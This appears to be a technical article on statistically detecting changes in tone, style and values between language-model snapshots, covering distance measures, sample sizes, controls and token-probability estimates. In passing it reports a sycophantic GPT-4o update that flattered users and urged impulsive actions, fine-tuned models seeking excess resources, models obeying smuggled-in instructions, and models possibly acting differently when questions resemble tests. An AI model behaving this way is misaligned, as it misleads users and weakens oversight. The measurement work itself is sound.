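# Measuring how a language model's open-ended replies change between snapshots

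## What is compared when two snapshots are compared

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt, which is the text it receives. Companies that offer these models publicly update them often, and an update can change how a model talks to people without changing how many exam questions it gets right. Researchers who study such changes collect free-form replies (advice, explanations, letters, small talk) from two versions of one model and estimate how and how much the replies differ.

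OpenAI released a change of this kind in April 2025, when a new version of GPT‑4o, one of its models, proved sycophantic. The company began moving ChatGPT's users to the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Late on Sunday the company edited the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words), and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the new version "overly flattering or agreeable". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

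OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts in mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good, including those aimed at behaviour. None of the evaluations used for deployment tracked sycophancy. In the A/B tests, a small number of users got the new version while OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some of them worried more about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

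The A/B tests measured approval, so they registered the change as an improvement. OpenAI's early assessment is that a new training signal, built from the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the update was trained to earn the same kind of ratings that the company then used to judge it. OpenAI's account gives no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the results it describes as "good" were.

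### Snapshots, and replies as draws

A snapshot, also called a checkpoint, is one fixed version of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI uses the term in this sense. In June 2025, it rolled back a snapshot of its model o4‑mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Below, P is the older of two snapshots and Q the newer. The Sunday edit to GPT‑4o's system prompt changed the replies without changing the weights, so a fair comparison of snapshots must keep the instructions and settings the same.

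Given a prompt, a snapshot computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats with new probabilities until the reply ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole reply y to the prompt x, written P(y | x) in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The same snapshot will usually give two different replies if it receives the same prompt twice. Both replies are drawn from the same probability distribution over possible replies, and an update changes that distribution.

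An invented example will show what follows from this. The older snapshot opens 5% of its replies with a sentence of flattery, the newer one 15%, and nothing else has changed. To keep the arithmetic clean, let every reply consist of an opening sentence, flattering or neutral, and a body that does not depend on the opening, and let the two rates hold for every prompt. (In a real model the opening would influence what comes after it.)

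If we draw one reply from each snapshot, the two match on flattery in 81.5% of pairs, nearly always because neither flatters. Only the newer reply flatters in about 14% of pairs, and only the older one in about 4%. Two replies from the older snapshot also differ 9.5% of the time. A single pair therefore gives almost no information about the change, even though the rate of flattery has tripled.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1, and no failing evaluation pointed to a cause. A single "goblin" in one answer was harmless, even charming, so the habit was noticeable only in the rate. That rate depended heavily on which replies were counted. A personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin".

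### Why benchmark scores miss it

A benchmark score is the share of replies marked right. It doesn't reflect flattery, because a right answer gets the same mark whether or not it opens with a compliment. OpenAI conceded in March 2026 that problems of tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks. Benchmarks can also miss changes because of how they collect answers. According to Gao and colleagues, outside audits of model services typically use greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. This checks only whether the top choices match, while the replies users receive are sampled from the full distribution.

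Averaging also lets changes cancel out, even changes in correctness. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared models with compressed copies that store their numbers in fewer bits. Across seven tasks, the copies' accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gains can roughly match losses because models tend to choose their wrong answers by a smaller margin of probability, so a small disturbance changes those answers more easily. One compressed copy of Llama 2 70B changed 5.0% of the answers that the original had right and 13.2% of those it had wrong. A compressed copy differs from a retrained snapshot, but gains and losses can offset each other in any pair of models.

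Dutta and colleagues therefore distinguish capability metrics, which grade each model by itself, from distance metrics, which compare one model with another. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, separates three things that accuracy combines: how far the distribution moved, how many token choices changed as a result, and how those choices affected the final answers. Accuracy may thus stay the same even when the distribution and the token choices have changed a good deal.

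### Tone, style and values

Three words for what may change need fixing, since people use them loosely.

Tone is the attitude a reply conveys towards the user. Suppose a user writes that their bread did not rise. One snapshot replies, "The starter was probably too cold. Keep it somewhere warmer and try again." The other replies, "Oh no, how frustrating after all that work! The starter was probably too cold. Keep it somewhere warmer and try again." Both replies give the same advice, but only the second expresses sympathy. The flattery example is also a change of tone.

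Style is the text's length, layout, vocabulary and sentence structure. Asked about train fares, one snapshot writes, "A day ticket costs 9 euros and a weekly pass 30, so the pass pays off from the fourth day." The other writes, "Day ticket: €9. Weekly pass: €30. Cheaper from day 4: the pass."

Values are what a reply recommends or approves when considerations conflict. For example, a user has noticed that a colleague pads his expenses. One reply is "Talk to him first; he may put it right himself." The other is "Report it; the rules apply to everyone." The two hardly differ in length or manner, so a measure of tone or style could easily miss the difference in values.

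The borders are soft. Sycophancy as OpenAI describes it covers both flattery, which is tone, and encouragement of impulsive actions, which belongs with values.

### Two measures of how far apart

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. An event here is any set of replies, such as all those that open with flattery. *Distributed Triangle Detection is Hard in Few Rounds* (2025), a paper in theoretical computer science, sets out two equivalent forms:

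$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A \big(P(A)-Q(A)\big)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The maximum is over all events A, and the sum is over all possible replies y. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no replies.

In the flattery example, every flattering reply is three times as probable under Q as under P, and every other reply is 0.85/0.95 times as probable. The differences therefore add up to 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 for flattering replies and 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 for the rest. The TV between the full distributions over texts is half the total of 0.20, or **0.10**. The total is halved because it counts the shifted probability twice, once for the replies that lose it and once for the replies that gain it. The TV equals the gap between 5% and 15% only because nothing else changed.

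KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over replies drawn from the first distribution:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the example gives 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85), or about 0.051. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.070, so KL depends on the direction and is not a distance in the strict sense. It also has no upper limit. If the older snapshot flattered once in a thousand replies and the newer one never did, TV would be 0.001 and D(P‖Q) would be infinite. TV is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). In the example, this bound is 0.16 and the actual TV is 0.10.

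Felicio computes TV and KL for the next token at each position in a text, then averages over positions. A TV of 0.10 per token is therefore a different finding from a TV of 0.10 between whole replies.

### How far, whether, and in what respect

TV and KL measure how far apart two distributions are, but not what changed. A ten-percentage-point rise in flattery and a ten-percentage-point rise in dangerous medical advice both give a TV of 0.10.

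A two-sample test checks whether P and Q differ at all. The analyst samples replies from each snapshot and computes a measure of the difference between the samples. They then estimate how large that measure tends to be when P = Q, for instance by repeatedly shuffling the replies between the two samples and recomputing it. If the observed value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values, the analyst rejects the hypothesis that P = Q. When nothing has changed, this procedure gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With few replies, power is low, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence that nothing changed. Given enough replies, a suitable test will detect even a rise in flattery from 5% to 5.1%, which hardly anyone would care about.

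The same calculation can sometimes both test whether two distributions of replies differ and estimate how far apart they are. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies from a different distribution than the weights Meta had released. Their test statistic also estimates distance, and by that estimate some services' replies were further from those of Meta's weights than if the provider had substituted a different language model.

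Users would probably most like a description of how the replies differ. When OpenAI announced a GPT‑4o update in August 2024, it said that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses had changed, but that working this out was still a matter of research. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a description. The share of replies with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Anyone can understand and check this, but it does not show how much else changed. The figures also apply to the user prompts that Kempf and colleagues drew on, and other prompts might call for tables more often, or never.

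### What a representation can lose

Almost all methods first convert each reply into something simpler, such as a yes or no for flattery, a cluster number, or an embedding, which is a vector that a separate model, the encoder, computes to represent the text. The data processing inequality applies to all of these conversions. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states that applying the same function to draws from two distributions, even a function that involves chance, can never increase the TV between them.

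Simplifying the replies cannot increase the largest gap in probability between the snapshots, because any event defined on the simplified replies is also an event on the full replies, namely the set of all texts whose simplified forms belong to it. The largest gap among these events cannot exceed the largest gap among all events, since they are only some of them. KL divergence cannot increase either, and when the replies are grouped into clusters, there is an exact formula for how much of it is lost.

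The flattery example shows the possible outcomes. The rater in the third row recognises 80% of flattering openings and wrongly reports flattery in 10% of neutral ones.

| What the analyst keeps of each reply | Older snapshot | Newer snapshot | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | 5% flattering | 15% flattering | 0.10 |
| Whether the opening flatters | 5% yes | 15% yes | 0.10 |
| An error-prone rater's yes or no | 13.5% yes | 20.5% yes | 0.07 |
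| Everything after the opening sentence | identical | identical | 0 |

The second row reduces a whole text to a single bit but keeps the full difference between the snapshots, because that bit is what changed. The last row removes the difference even though it keeps nearly all the words, so neither more replies nor a better statistic would reveal it. A measure of zero is therefore compatible with a large change in whatever the simplification removed, but a real difference between the simplified replies proves that the replies themselves differ.

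That proof depends on treating both sides alike. If someone updates the encoder between the two runs, tells the raters which snapshot wrote what, or cuts one snapshot's replies at a shorter length, a difference can appear that the snapshots did not produce. The rule also concerns the true distributions. Two finite samples from a single snapshot will differ a little by chance, so analysts need a control. Distances between embeddings have their own units, so the 0.10 does not limit them. One encoder may place flattering and neutral openings far apart, while another may place them very close together. If the two distributions of replies are identical, their distributions of embeddings are too, so the distance between them is still zero.

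Comparing whole replies is impractical with small samples because too many different replies are possible. Gao and colleagues mention a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens for Llama 3 and replies of 250 tokens as ordinary figures, which allow roughly 10^1277 different texts for each prompt. Nearly all of these are gibberish with almost no probability, but enough sensible ones remain that two small samples may contain no repeated replies, and so no exact matches to count. A measure meant for a few hundred long replies therefore has to ignore part of the text, and for some measures that part will include the flattering sentence.

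## Collecting the replies and the controls

An analyst can compare two snapshots only on prompts that both have answered, so the choice of prompts often determines whether a change is detected. How the analyst samples the replies also matters, because statistical analysis can't correct mistakes made when collecting them.

### Drawing the replies

The analyst first chooses the prompts, which can come from everyday traffic or target one behaviour. Everyday traffic consists of prompts that real users sent for their own reasons. Kempf and colleagues, for instance, gave both of the models they compared 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Targeted prompts are meant to bring out the behaviour being studied. In a prompt meant to bring out flattery, a user might paste in a poem and ask what the model thinks of it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated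 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needs.

The settings must be the same for both snapshots: the system prompt, the maximum length, any tools, and the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make replies vary less, unless the lower temperature is itself the object of study, because doing so alters the behaviour and can increase the variation between prompts. In the flattery example, a temperature of zero would hide the tripled rate, because it amounts to greedy decoding, which would pick the neutral opening in both snapshots.

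Reasoning is another setting to fix and report. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5‑9B, a small open model, on medical answers, three quarters of which were subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model declined extra resources 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model declined them 30 points less often than the copy.

The analyst then draws several replies per prompt from each snapshot, each in a fresh conversation, alternating between the snapshots to guard against changes in the service itself. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT‑4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average score and moved it by as much as 14% of the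 scale. They suggest server load as a cause, without direct evidence, and performance on a single physics problem is weak evidence about tone. Still, if the analyst sampled the older snapshot on a Sunday night and the newer one on a Tuesday afternoon, a cycle like this would look like the effect of an update.

Incomplete and missing replies also belong in the record. Kaplan's fine-tuned reasoning models often ran out of tokens before answering, and those attempts were discarded and rerun. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change, because the change seemed greater when the models reasoned longest.

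Finally, the analyst sets aside some prompts, with all the replies to them, before reading anything. If the analyst searches many traits for the largest difference, chance will have exaggerated the one chosen, and testing it on fresh prompts corrects for that. Kaplan chose to study one trait because replies to the questions about resources dropped by about 18 points in a preliminary run. On new questions written for the main study, the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was imprecise enough to be compatible with the second, but some shrinkage should be expected.

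### How many replies, and on which prompts

Suppose the analyst already knows which trait to look for and can count it without error. Let p be its rate in the older snapshot and q its rate in the newer one. If each snapshot gives one reply to each of n prompts, and the prompts are a random draw, the number needed is about

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]}{(q-p)^2}$$

The bracket contains the variances of the two yes-or-no counts, and the denominator is the squared gap. The z terms come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test for a rise, and 0.842 for 80% power. The square of their sum is about 6.18. For flattery rates of 5% and 15%, the formula gives 6.18 × 0.175 / 0.01, or **about 110 replies a side**. A test for a change in either direction would need about 137.

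Because the gap is squared in the denominator, small changes take far more replies to detect. A rise from 5% to 5.1% would take nearly 600,000 replies a side. Rating errors also increase the number needed. With the error-prone rater from the previous section, who reports flattery in 13.5% and 20.5% of replies, the analyst would need about 350 a side. Kaplan applies the same arithmetic to published rates of misaligned answers, which are often below 1%. Telling 0.4% from 0.9% in a two-sided test takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, more than many studies have.

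The rates p and q depend on the prompts, and prompts that don't elicit a behaviour dilute the difference between them. Suppose that 2% of everyday prompts elicit some behaviour, that the older snapshot never shows it, and that the newer one shows it in half of its replies to those prompts. Across all everyday prompts, the rate rises from 0 to 1%, and the formula gives a sample size of about 610 replies per snapshot. On the eliciting prompts alone, the rate rises from 0 to 50%, and the formula gives 6, but it is unreliable for such small samples. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible arrangements directly, requires 10 replies per snapshot on the eliciting prompts and about 670 on everyday prompts. A batch of 610 everyday prompts contains only about 12 that elicit the behaviour, and nearly all the evidence comes from the replies to those 12.

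Averaging over traits also dilutes changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run, two of the seven traits clearly shifted, but the overall score did not move.

Targeted prompts require the analyst to know in advance what to target, and OpenAI's testers in April 2025 did not. A rise to 50% on targeted prompts doesn't show how often users will meet the behaviour. That depends on the 2% figure, which can only come from everyday traffic. Models may also behave differently when a question looks like a test, and two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for resembling one. Among the 30 questions about resources, drift was no larger or smaller for those that looked more like tests, which is mildly reassuring. It is sensible to collect replies to both kinds of prompt and report the results separately.

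### Pooled and per-prompt comparison

The analyst can pool each snapshot's replies and compare the two pools. This works well for the flattery example, where the rise is the same for every prompt. But suppose the older snapshot flatters in 15% of replies to every prompt, while the newer one flatters in 25% of replies to half of the prompts, perhaps those where users show their own work, and in 5% of replies to the rest. The pooled rate is 15% for both snapshots, so comparing pooled rates would miss the change no matter how many replies the analyst collected.

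A per-prompt comparison measures the difference on each prompt first and then averages. It must average the sizes of the differences, because averaging +10 and −10 would only give the pooled zero again. On every prompt here, the TV is 0.10, so the average is 0.10. In general, for n prompts,

$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\tfrac1n\sum_x P(\cdot\,|\,x),\ \tfrac1n\sum_x Q(\cdot\,|\,x)\Big)\ \le\ \tfrac1n\sum_x \mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot\,|\,x),\,Q(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)$$

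Pooling replies across prompts can hide a difference between snapshots, but it can't create one if both snapshots answered the same prompts equally often. How much it hides depends on what the analyst keeps of each reply. The topic is usually clear from the full text, so a measure that captured both topic and flattery could in principle detect the change even in pooled replies.

Per-prompt comparison needs more replies per prompt than one might expect. With five replies per prompt from each side, two samples from an unchanged snapshot that flatters 15% of the time differ by an average of 16.5 percentage points per prompt by chance. Two samples from the changed pair differ by 17.7, so the real change is almost undetectable. One remedy is to split the replies to each prompt into two halves, compute the signed gap between the snapshots in each half, and multiply the two gaps. Because chance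 errors in the halves are independent, the product averages zero when nothing has changed and 0.10², or 0.01, for the changed pair. Gao and colleagues instead build the matching of prompts into their test's kernel, the function that scores how similar two replies are.

Statisticians call this problem conditional two-sample testing, which means testing whether two populations have the same distribution of outcomes at each value of another variable, here the prompt. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves that, unless the analyst adds assumptions, this is not possible to do usefully when the other variable is continuous, such as temperature or income. Any test that keeps false alarms to 5% for all such distributions will detect any given difference at most 5% of the time. Roughly, this is because a continuous variable never takes exactly the same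 value twice, so the data never contain two outcomes under identical conditions.

Analysts can put the same prompt to both snapshots as many times as they like, so comparing replies on a fixed list of prompts becomes a set of ordinary two-sample tests. With only one reply per prompt from each snapshot, it is harder to test each prompt separately. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) addresses that case by drawing on observations with similar values. Here those would be replies to similar prompts, so the result would depend on how similarity is defined.

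### Replies to one prompt are not independent evidence

Suppose an analyst collects the 610 replies from the dilution example as 61 replies to each of ten everyday prompts. There is an 82% chance that none of the ten prompts elicits the behaviour, in which case both snapshots score zero. If exactly one does, the newer snapshot's measured rate will be near 5%, five times the true rate. For generalising to other prompts, the 610 replies provide only ten independent pieces of evidence.

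Miller gives a sample-size formula that keeps the two sources of variation apart. With the z terms as above, n prompts and K replies to each prompt from each snapshot, it reads

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_Q^2}{K}\right)$$

Here δ is the average difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the true difference from prompt to prompt, and the two σ² terms are the average variances among replies to the same prompt. More replies per prompt reduce only the contribution of the σ² terms. In the flattery example, the difference is 10 points on every prompt, so ω² is zero, and 11 prompts with ten replies each do as well as 110 prompts with one. In the dilution example, ω² is 0.0049. Five replies per prompt cut the number of prompts from 610 to about 365 but triple the total number of replies, and adding more replies per prompt cannot reduce the number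 of prompts below about 300.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared correctness scores for a large number of model pairs and usually found more noise from the sampling of answers than from the choice of questions. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, the standard error due to the questions was only about a sixth of that due to the answers. These results favour collecting several replies per prompt. However, Wang measured correctness on coding and mathematics problems, and the choice of prompts could easily matter more when measuring a change of tone that only certain prompts elicit.

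Giving both snapshots the same prompts also removes variation that the snapshots share. Prompts that draw flattery from any model raise both rates, so their effect largely cancels in the difference. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, pairing the answers by question and averaging over repeated answers to each one reduces the smallest significant difference between two typical models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

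The error estimate has to account for the grouping of replies by prompt. To get an interval, the analyst draws prompts at random from the list, with replacement, keeps every reply to each drawn prompt, recomputes the measure, and repeats this a few thousand times. Kaplan did this 10,000 times, drawing each question together with all six of its paraphrases, because the correlation among paraphrases had multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

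If the snapshots are identical, any reply to a prompt could equally have come from either of them, so a permutation test should shuffle the snapshot labels among the replies to each prompt, not across prompts. Shuffling across prompts would give one snapshot more of the poems and the other more of the tax questions, an imbalance that the real data don't have. That would inflate the differences expected by chance and reduce the test's power.

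### The same-snapshot control

Before comparing P with Q, the analyst should compare P with itself by drawing two independent samples from this older snapshot. Both samples should use the same prompts and number of replies as the real comparison, and go through the same steps. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise or a fault in the procedure. Repeating the check on Q is worthwhile because the newer snapshot may be more variable.

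The amount of noise depends heavily on what one measures. Averages over many questions are fairly steady. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred family of models, reports three runs of each model on every benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, with standard deviations of up to 4.2 points. A rate based on few cases can change a lot even when the main score does not. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which tests models that bargain on a user's behalf, one model's success rate was 30%, 30% and 29% over three runs, while its rate of obeying instructions smuggled into the conversation was 57%, 46% and 47%.

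Scores for single replies are much less stable than averages over many prompts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) sampled an unmodified model twice on each of 220 prompts and had a judge model rate every reply from 1 to 7. The average difference between the two runs was −0.05, well within chance, but the differences on individual prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94. On 40 hard problems with checkable answers, the two runs were both right or both wrong only 31 times.

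Wording varies even more. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, reran prompts on GPT‑4o mini at temperature 0.7 and got a new text almost every time, with an average word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study is small and its data are not yet public. Content can also change. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments, and on average less than a quarter of the themes matched between two runs.

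Bagal and colleagues averaged over all pairs of runs. Because one odd run affects every pair that contains it, they resampled whole runs instead of pairs. The same precaution applies to measures that average distances over pairs of replies.

With enough extra replies, the control can itself serve as a test. In a version that Gao and colleagues describe, the analyst compares the value observed between P and Q with values from many fresh pairs of samples from the older snapshot, rather than from shuffled replies. The spread of the control values also sets a minimum for any tolerance, because a lower one would trigger alarms for an unchanged model.

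Comparing two samples from the same model also tests the whole procedure for false alarms. Kaplan's drift study did this for 40 model configurations. On the questions about resources, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. But readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server instances. If P and Q run on different machines, a control on one machine won't capture that variation, so the analyst should run P on both.

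### Planted changes

A measure that always returned zero would pass the same-snapshot control, so the analyst also needs to check that the measure detects a known change. The simplest way is to edit the older snapshot's replies. Adding a flattering first sentence to a random 10 in every 95 neutral replies reproduces the flattery example exactly, because it raises the rate of flattering openings from 5% to 15% and changes nothing else.

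Most changes are harder to paste in, so the analyst uses system prompts to make the older snapshot produce them. The analyst can instruct it to express sympathy before it answers (tone), to write in clipped notes (style), or to put rules above loyalty when the two conflict (values). Mixing these replies with ordinary ones in known proportions varies the dose, which is the share of replies with the change. Planting all three kinds of change is important because a measure that detects clipped notes at a dose of 5% may miss a change of values at 50%.

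A planted change also has to run on the prompts that the real comparison will use. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026), the choice of system prompt explained 43% of the variation in similarity between outputs on a set of school mathematics problems, where models write out their steps in different ways, but under 2% on MMLU, an exam whose questions mostly have one standard answer.

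Light fine-tuning, a short round of further training, is closer to a real update because it changes the weights. Kaplan fixed the training set at 6,000 question-and-answer pairs and varied only the share of harmful answers. Compared with a copy trained only on correct answers, Qwen with reasoning off declined extra resources less often, by about 5 points at a 25% share, 15 at 50%, 30 at 75% and 43 at 100%. The comparison copy is needed because training on correct advice can also change behavior. It lowered a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points from its level before any fine-tuning. Someone who plants flattery by fine-tuning should likewise train a second copy on the same replies without the flattery. Otherwise, a change in the measure may reflect a side effect of the training.

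*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) introduces TinyChange, which makes 58 variants of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extends the fine-tuning to 4,096 steps and compares several detection methods on the variants. This ranks the methods by the smallest change they detect, but the size of a change is measured in training steps or deleted weights, which don't translate into an amount of flattery.

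From planted changes the analyst can draw a power curve for each measure. For every dose, one draws samples of the intended size from the original and the altered replies, runs the test, repeats this a few hundred times and records how often the test rejects. At dose zero the rate should be about 5%. For a direct count of flattery with 110 replies a side and a starting rate of 5%, the formula predicts these values:

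| Planted rise in flattery | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| 5 points | 41% |
| 10 points | 81% |
| 15 points | 96% |

When only flattery has changed, a direct count uses all the relevant evidence, so no measure could do much better than these figures with independent replies. A general-purpose measure that reaches 80% only when flattery rises by 40 points would be a poor way to look for flattery, though it may do better on changes that nobody thought to count.

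Much of the analysis can be tested before collecting any replies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes simulating each main statistic twice in advance, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. One simulation showed that a naive comparison would have produced a spurious result.

However, a power curve may not hold under new conditions. In the study of output quality, Kaplan included two altered models that had lost 0.59 and 1.05 rating points in an earlier experiment, and recorded those losses as predictions. The judge detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted. Kaplan attributes the gap to switching from greedy decoding to sampling and adding a group of harder mathematics and coding problems.

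## Comparing token probabilities

An analyst with access to both snapshots' token probabilities can compare whole replies even when the two samples share no text. The analyst can take a reply from P and calculate the probability of that exact text under both P and Q, even if Q would almost never produce it. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who downloads open weights for both snapshots.

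### Estimating the KL divergence

The analyst samples replies from P and feeds each one through both snapshots, noting the probability that each snapshot gives to every token in turn. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole reply, and subtracting Q's total from P's gives the log-ratio. The average over M replies estimates the KL divergence:

$$\widehat{D}(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{P(y_m\,|\,x_m)}{Q(y_m\,|\,x_m)}$$

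Here y_m is a reply that P gave to the prompt x_m. Scoring must use the same temperature and other settings as sampling. If the model reasons before it answers, the analyst must also score the reasoning, because the probability of the answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. The result may then overstate the difference that users see.

For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose that every reply is one token long and that only three tokens are possible.

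| Token | P | Q | ln(P/Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.154 |
| "The" | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.034 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.303 |

Weighting the last column by P's probabilities gives D(P‖Q) = 0.148. Reversing the signs and weighting by Q's probabilities gives D(Q‖P) = 0.075. The TV is 0.10 either way. The two KL values differ mainly because of "Sorry", which has by far the largest log-ratio. It makes up 10% of P's replies but only 1% of Q's, so it gets little weight in D(Q‖P). D(P‖Q) is therefore more sensitive to replies the update suppressed, and D(Q‖P) to replies it introduced. An analyst who doesn't know which to expect should sample from both snapshots and compute both divergences.

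The estimate is right on average, but it is noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. In the flattery example, a neutral reply from P has a log-ratio of 0.11 and a flattering one has −1.10. In a sample of 20 replies, two or more flattering ones make the average negative, which happens about 26% of the time.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) presents a less noisy estimate. At each position, both models produce probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so the analyst can calculate the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions instead of using only the token that P picked. The analyst then adds these values along each reply and averages the totals over replies. This estimates the same quantity as before, because the KL divergence between whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences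 at each token. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. In the flattery example, if the first token determines whether the opening flatters, every reply gives exactly 0.051.

Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT‑2 model that wrote film reviews so that it wrote positive ones. They gave the fine-tuned model the first few words of 512 reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model to the original was 6.76. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.16 for the simple average and 0.11 for the token-by-token version. A popular correction that keeps the simple average from going negative had a standard deviation of 2.54 and an average that was too low. Both problems arose because the fine-tuned model seldom wrote negative reviews, to which the original model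 assigned high probability.

### What a small value guarantees

A small KL divergence limits how much any trait's rate can have changed, including traits nobody checked. The rate can't change by more than the TV, and Pinsker's inequality caps the TV at √(KL/2), with KL in nats (natural logarithms). In the flattery example, D(Q‖P) gives a bound of 0.19 and D(P‖Q) gives 0.16, both well above the true value of 0.10.

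Useful bounds require very small divergences. To guarantee that no trait's frequency changed by more than ten percentage points, the KL divergence between whole replies must be at most 0.02 nats. For a 300-token reply, that is an average of less than 0.0001 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 3 nats and Pinsker's bound is 1.22, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds TV by √(1 − e^(−KL)), always stays below 1, but here it gives 0.97, which is hardly more useful.

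A shift of 0.01 nats per token is slight, like that of a snapshot that used to choose equally between "but" and "however" and now chooses them 57% and 43% of the time. If 300 independent choices all shift this much, though, a typical reply from P is about e³, or 20, times as probable under P as under Q. A program with both sets of probabilities could identify the right snapshot for nearly nine replies in ten, and the TV is roughly 0.78. Pinsker's bound is loose here, but a sharper one could not help much, because the distributions over whole texts are far apart, even though a reader might see no difference between them.

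### How far apart real models are

*Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) gives figures to compare such numbers with. The researchers recorded the log-probabilities that many open models gave to the same 10,000 texts, which averaged 972 bytes. For similar models, the KL divergence is about half the variance, across texts, of the difference between two models' log-probabilities, so it can be estimated from these records. The paper reports the estimates in bits per byte of text. The last column below converts them to nats for a text of average length.

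| Models compared | Bits per byte | Nats per text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M after 100,000 and 101,000 training steps | 0.023 | 16 |
| Pythia 410M after 10,000 and 11,000 training steps | 0.069 | 47 |
| Pythia 410M trained with different random seeds | 0.11 | 74 |
| Llama 3 models and their fine-tuned versions (median) | 0.20 | 135 |
| All 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models (median) | 0.40 | 270 |
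| Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B | 1.7 | 1,100 |

Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from training. Even the two closest checkpoints in the table differ by 16 nats per text, well above the 2 nats at which Pinsker's bound reaches 1. Changing the seed, which affects only the initial weights and the order of the training data, produces a larger divergence than a thousand late training steps.

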